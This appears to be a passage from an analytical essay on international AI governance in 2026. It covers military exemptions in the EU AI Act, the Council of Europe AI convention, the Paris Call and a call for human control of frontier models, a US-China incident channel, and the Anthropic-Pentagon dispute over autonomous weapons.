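The prediction about exemptions is much more accurate. Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act therefore requires human oversight of a bank's credit-scoring software but not of a Harpy loitering munition. The same general-purpose model can be covered when a bank uses it and exempt when a military headquarters does.

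The exclusion reflects more than military advantage, because the EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states. The Act's preamble also calls international law the more appropriate framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. EU legislators thus left the question to international law, but governments in Geneva still cannot agree whether to write binding rules on autonomous weapons.

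In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed it on the day it opened for signature. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists it among the international responses to AI, most of which are declarations and principles. The treaty counts against the prediction that pledges come before treaties, at least for AI in general.

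The convention is weaker evidence about frontier AI. It excludes national defence and does not require states to apply it to activities that protect national security. States also have considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies. States must ensure "adequate" oversight suited to the context, but no provision specifies what a person must do. A signature does not bind a state until it ratifies the treaty. Governments could sign quickly partly because they gave up little by doing so.

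### The Paris Call and the call for control

Two declarations in the autumn of 2026 dealt with frontier models more directly. On 21 September, the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They wrote that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control" but did not specify how much control. They asked companies for mandatory testing before release, and asked UN members to explore an international institution that could verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

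Türkiye, Estonia and Latvia signed. All three had abstained on the 2024 weapons resolution, according to the voting record in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They may find human control easier to accept for civilian AI, or they may not mind a document without legal force. The United States, China and Russia were not on the published list of signatories.

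The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted. The copy on Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments, including Britain, France, Japan and Canada, though early reports had named six. The copy also lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, while Stanciuc (2026) counted ten in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

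The signatories named "loss of control" as a risk and promised a common framework for evaluating models. Developers committed to having mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This commitment is more concrete than "human control", but nobody agreed on when a developer must use the mechanisms. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence adds "as appropriate". These qualifiers leave developers room to limit evaluation, and delegates in Geneva argued over Israel's use of similar wording, "where appropriate".

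CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call was too weak, and Stanciuc noted that it set no shared risk limits. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Both declarations fit the predictions about wording, pledges and coalitions. In September, Trump had also brought together several American technology executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

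At a summit in Washington in late September, however, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The channel doesn't limit either country's AI, so the agreement fits the fifth prediction more than it contradicts the fourth. It still shows that the two countries can cooperate when both fear an accident.

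Amodei's advice to the Security Council followed the same logic. It included narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Most states have already renounced those weapons, so they would give up little by agreeing.

### A framework within a year

On 23 November, two days after the Review Conference ended, UN Secretary-General Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. He was speaking at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, where participants also urged support for an initiative to keep frontier AI under human control (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according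 to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

"Framework" leaves the legal form open, much as "instrument" does in the GGE's mandate. The deadline also has a discouraging precedent. Guterres asked in 2023 for a weapons treaty by 2026, but Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that in 2026 he was still telling the Security Council that governments should urgently start negotiating one.

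Given its current position, the United States is unlikely to join a binding framework by November 2027. At the General Assembly in September, Trump said the country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He promised to watch the technology closely but said the United States would "encourage it, not rein it in."

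The UN has also kept military AI separate from other AI. The resolution that set up its scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance limits both to non-military uses. Military AI has its own talks, which will continue in Geneva in 2027 and 2028. According to SIPRI, states have yet to agree on what those talks should produce. A general model that can do both military and non-military work will fall partly under each process.

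### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Autonomous weapons were one subject of a dispute over Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model. Anthropic was willing to let the armed forces use Claude, but not for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded to be able to use it for any lawful purpose, and a $200 million contract collapsed, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026).

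In March 2026, after months of negotiations, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Trump also banned the company's products across the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing business with it. Anthropic sued.

In late August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*). At the end of September, Anthropic had defeated the broader bans but not the exclusion from military contracts, and was considering an appeal to the full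 court.

The Pentagon's case had some merit. An army needs to know that its software will work in combat, and the appeals court took seriously the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. There is also a democratic objection to letting a company decide which lawful operations an elected government may carry out. SIPRI reports that in the UN's discussions of military AI, states have insisted that decisions about governance "should remain the sole prerogative of states".

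Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Better technology could eventually remove this objection, which is narrower than the campaigners' view that a machine should never decide to kill.

For a while, Anthropic had set a limit that governments in Geneva could not agree on. But a supplier's limit covers only its own products, so a government can buy from someone else, and here it also punished the supplier. The dispute supports the prediction about exemptions and extends it to private contracts, where the Pentagon resisted limits as it had in a treaty. It also exposes a conflict with the Paris Call, which Anthropic later signed. Outside the military, the ability to shut a model down is a safety feature, but an army that relies on the model may see it as a threat.

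### The case that the comparison misleads

The CCW is an unusual case from which to predict AI rules, because any one government can block a decision there. The EU passed its AI Act without needing American or Chinese consent, and the Act covers foreign companies that sell in the EU, so an American developer that wants European customers has to comply. Russia has no similar commercial reason to accept European rules for its drones.

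The signatures in Paris also suggest that a coalition without the leading powers could achieve more for general AI than for weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed although the US government did not, whereas a weapons treaty without the United States would not cover any of the American arsenal. The coalition's success would depend on the companies wanting access to its markets and on their own governments letting them cooperate.

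The incentives differ too. Armies buy weapons to gain an advantage over an enemy, but most buyers of AI want a system that does what they ask. A company whose agents break into other companies' computers risks losing customers and paying damages. On 24 November Guterres compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, where people trust the technology because governments hold its makers to account. Under the 1944 convention on civil aviation, states recognise each other's aircraft and pilot certificates if these meet minimum standards. A country that ignores the standards risks losing access to other countries' airports. If AI develops like aviation, we can predict little about its future from a failed weapons treaty.

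A sudden disaster could also change governments' positions faster than the gradual spread of autonomous weapons has. Chesterman notes that the League of Nations and the UN followed world wars, and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Within three months of the July attack on Hugging Face, 20 countries had issued a declaration, the Security Council had met, and the United States and China had an incident channel. In Geneva, it took three years just to replace informal meetings with a formal group. But *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* contrasts the lack of consensus on AI risks with the unified response to Hiroshima, and the July incident did not make the United States accept global rules.

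These objections are persuasive for AI that companies sell to the public, where aviation is probably a better guide than the Geneva talks. They are less persuasive for the most capable models, which the US and Chinese governments increasingly treat as strategic assets. A government that expects such a model to help it win a war has the same reason to refuse limits as one that owns autonomous drones. Because companies sell the same models to the public and to governments, civilian and military uses are harder to regulate separately than they are in aviation, where airliners and bombers are different aircraft.
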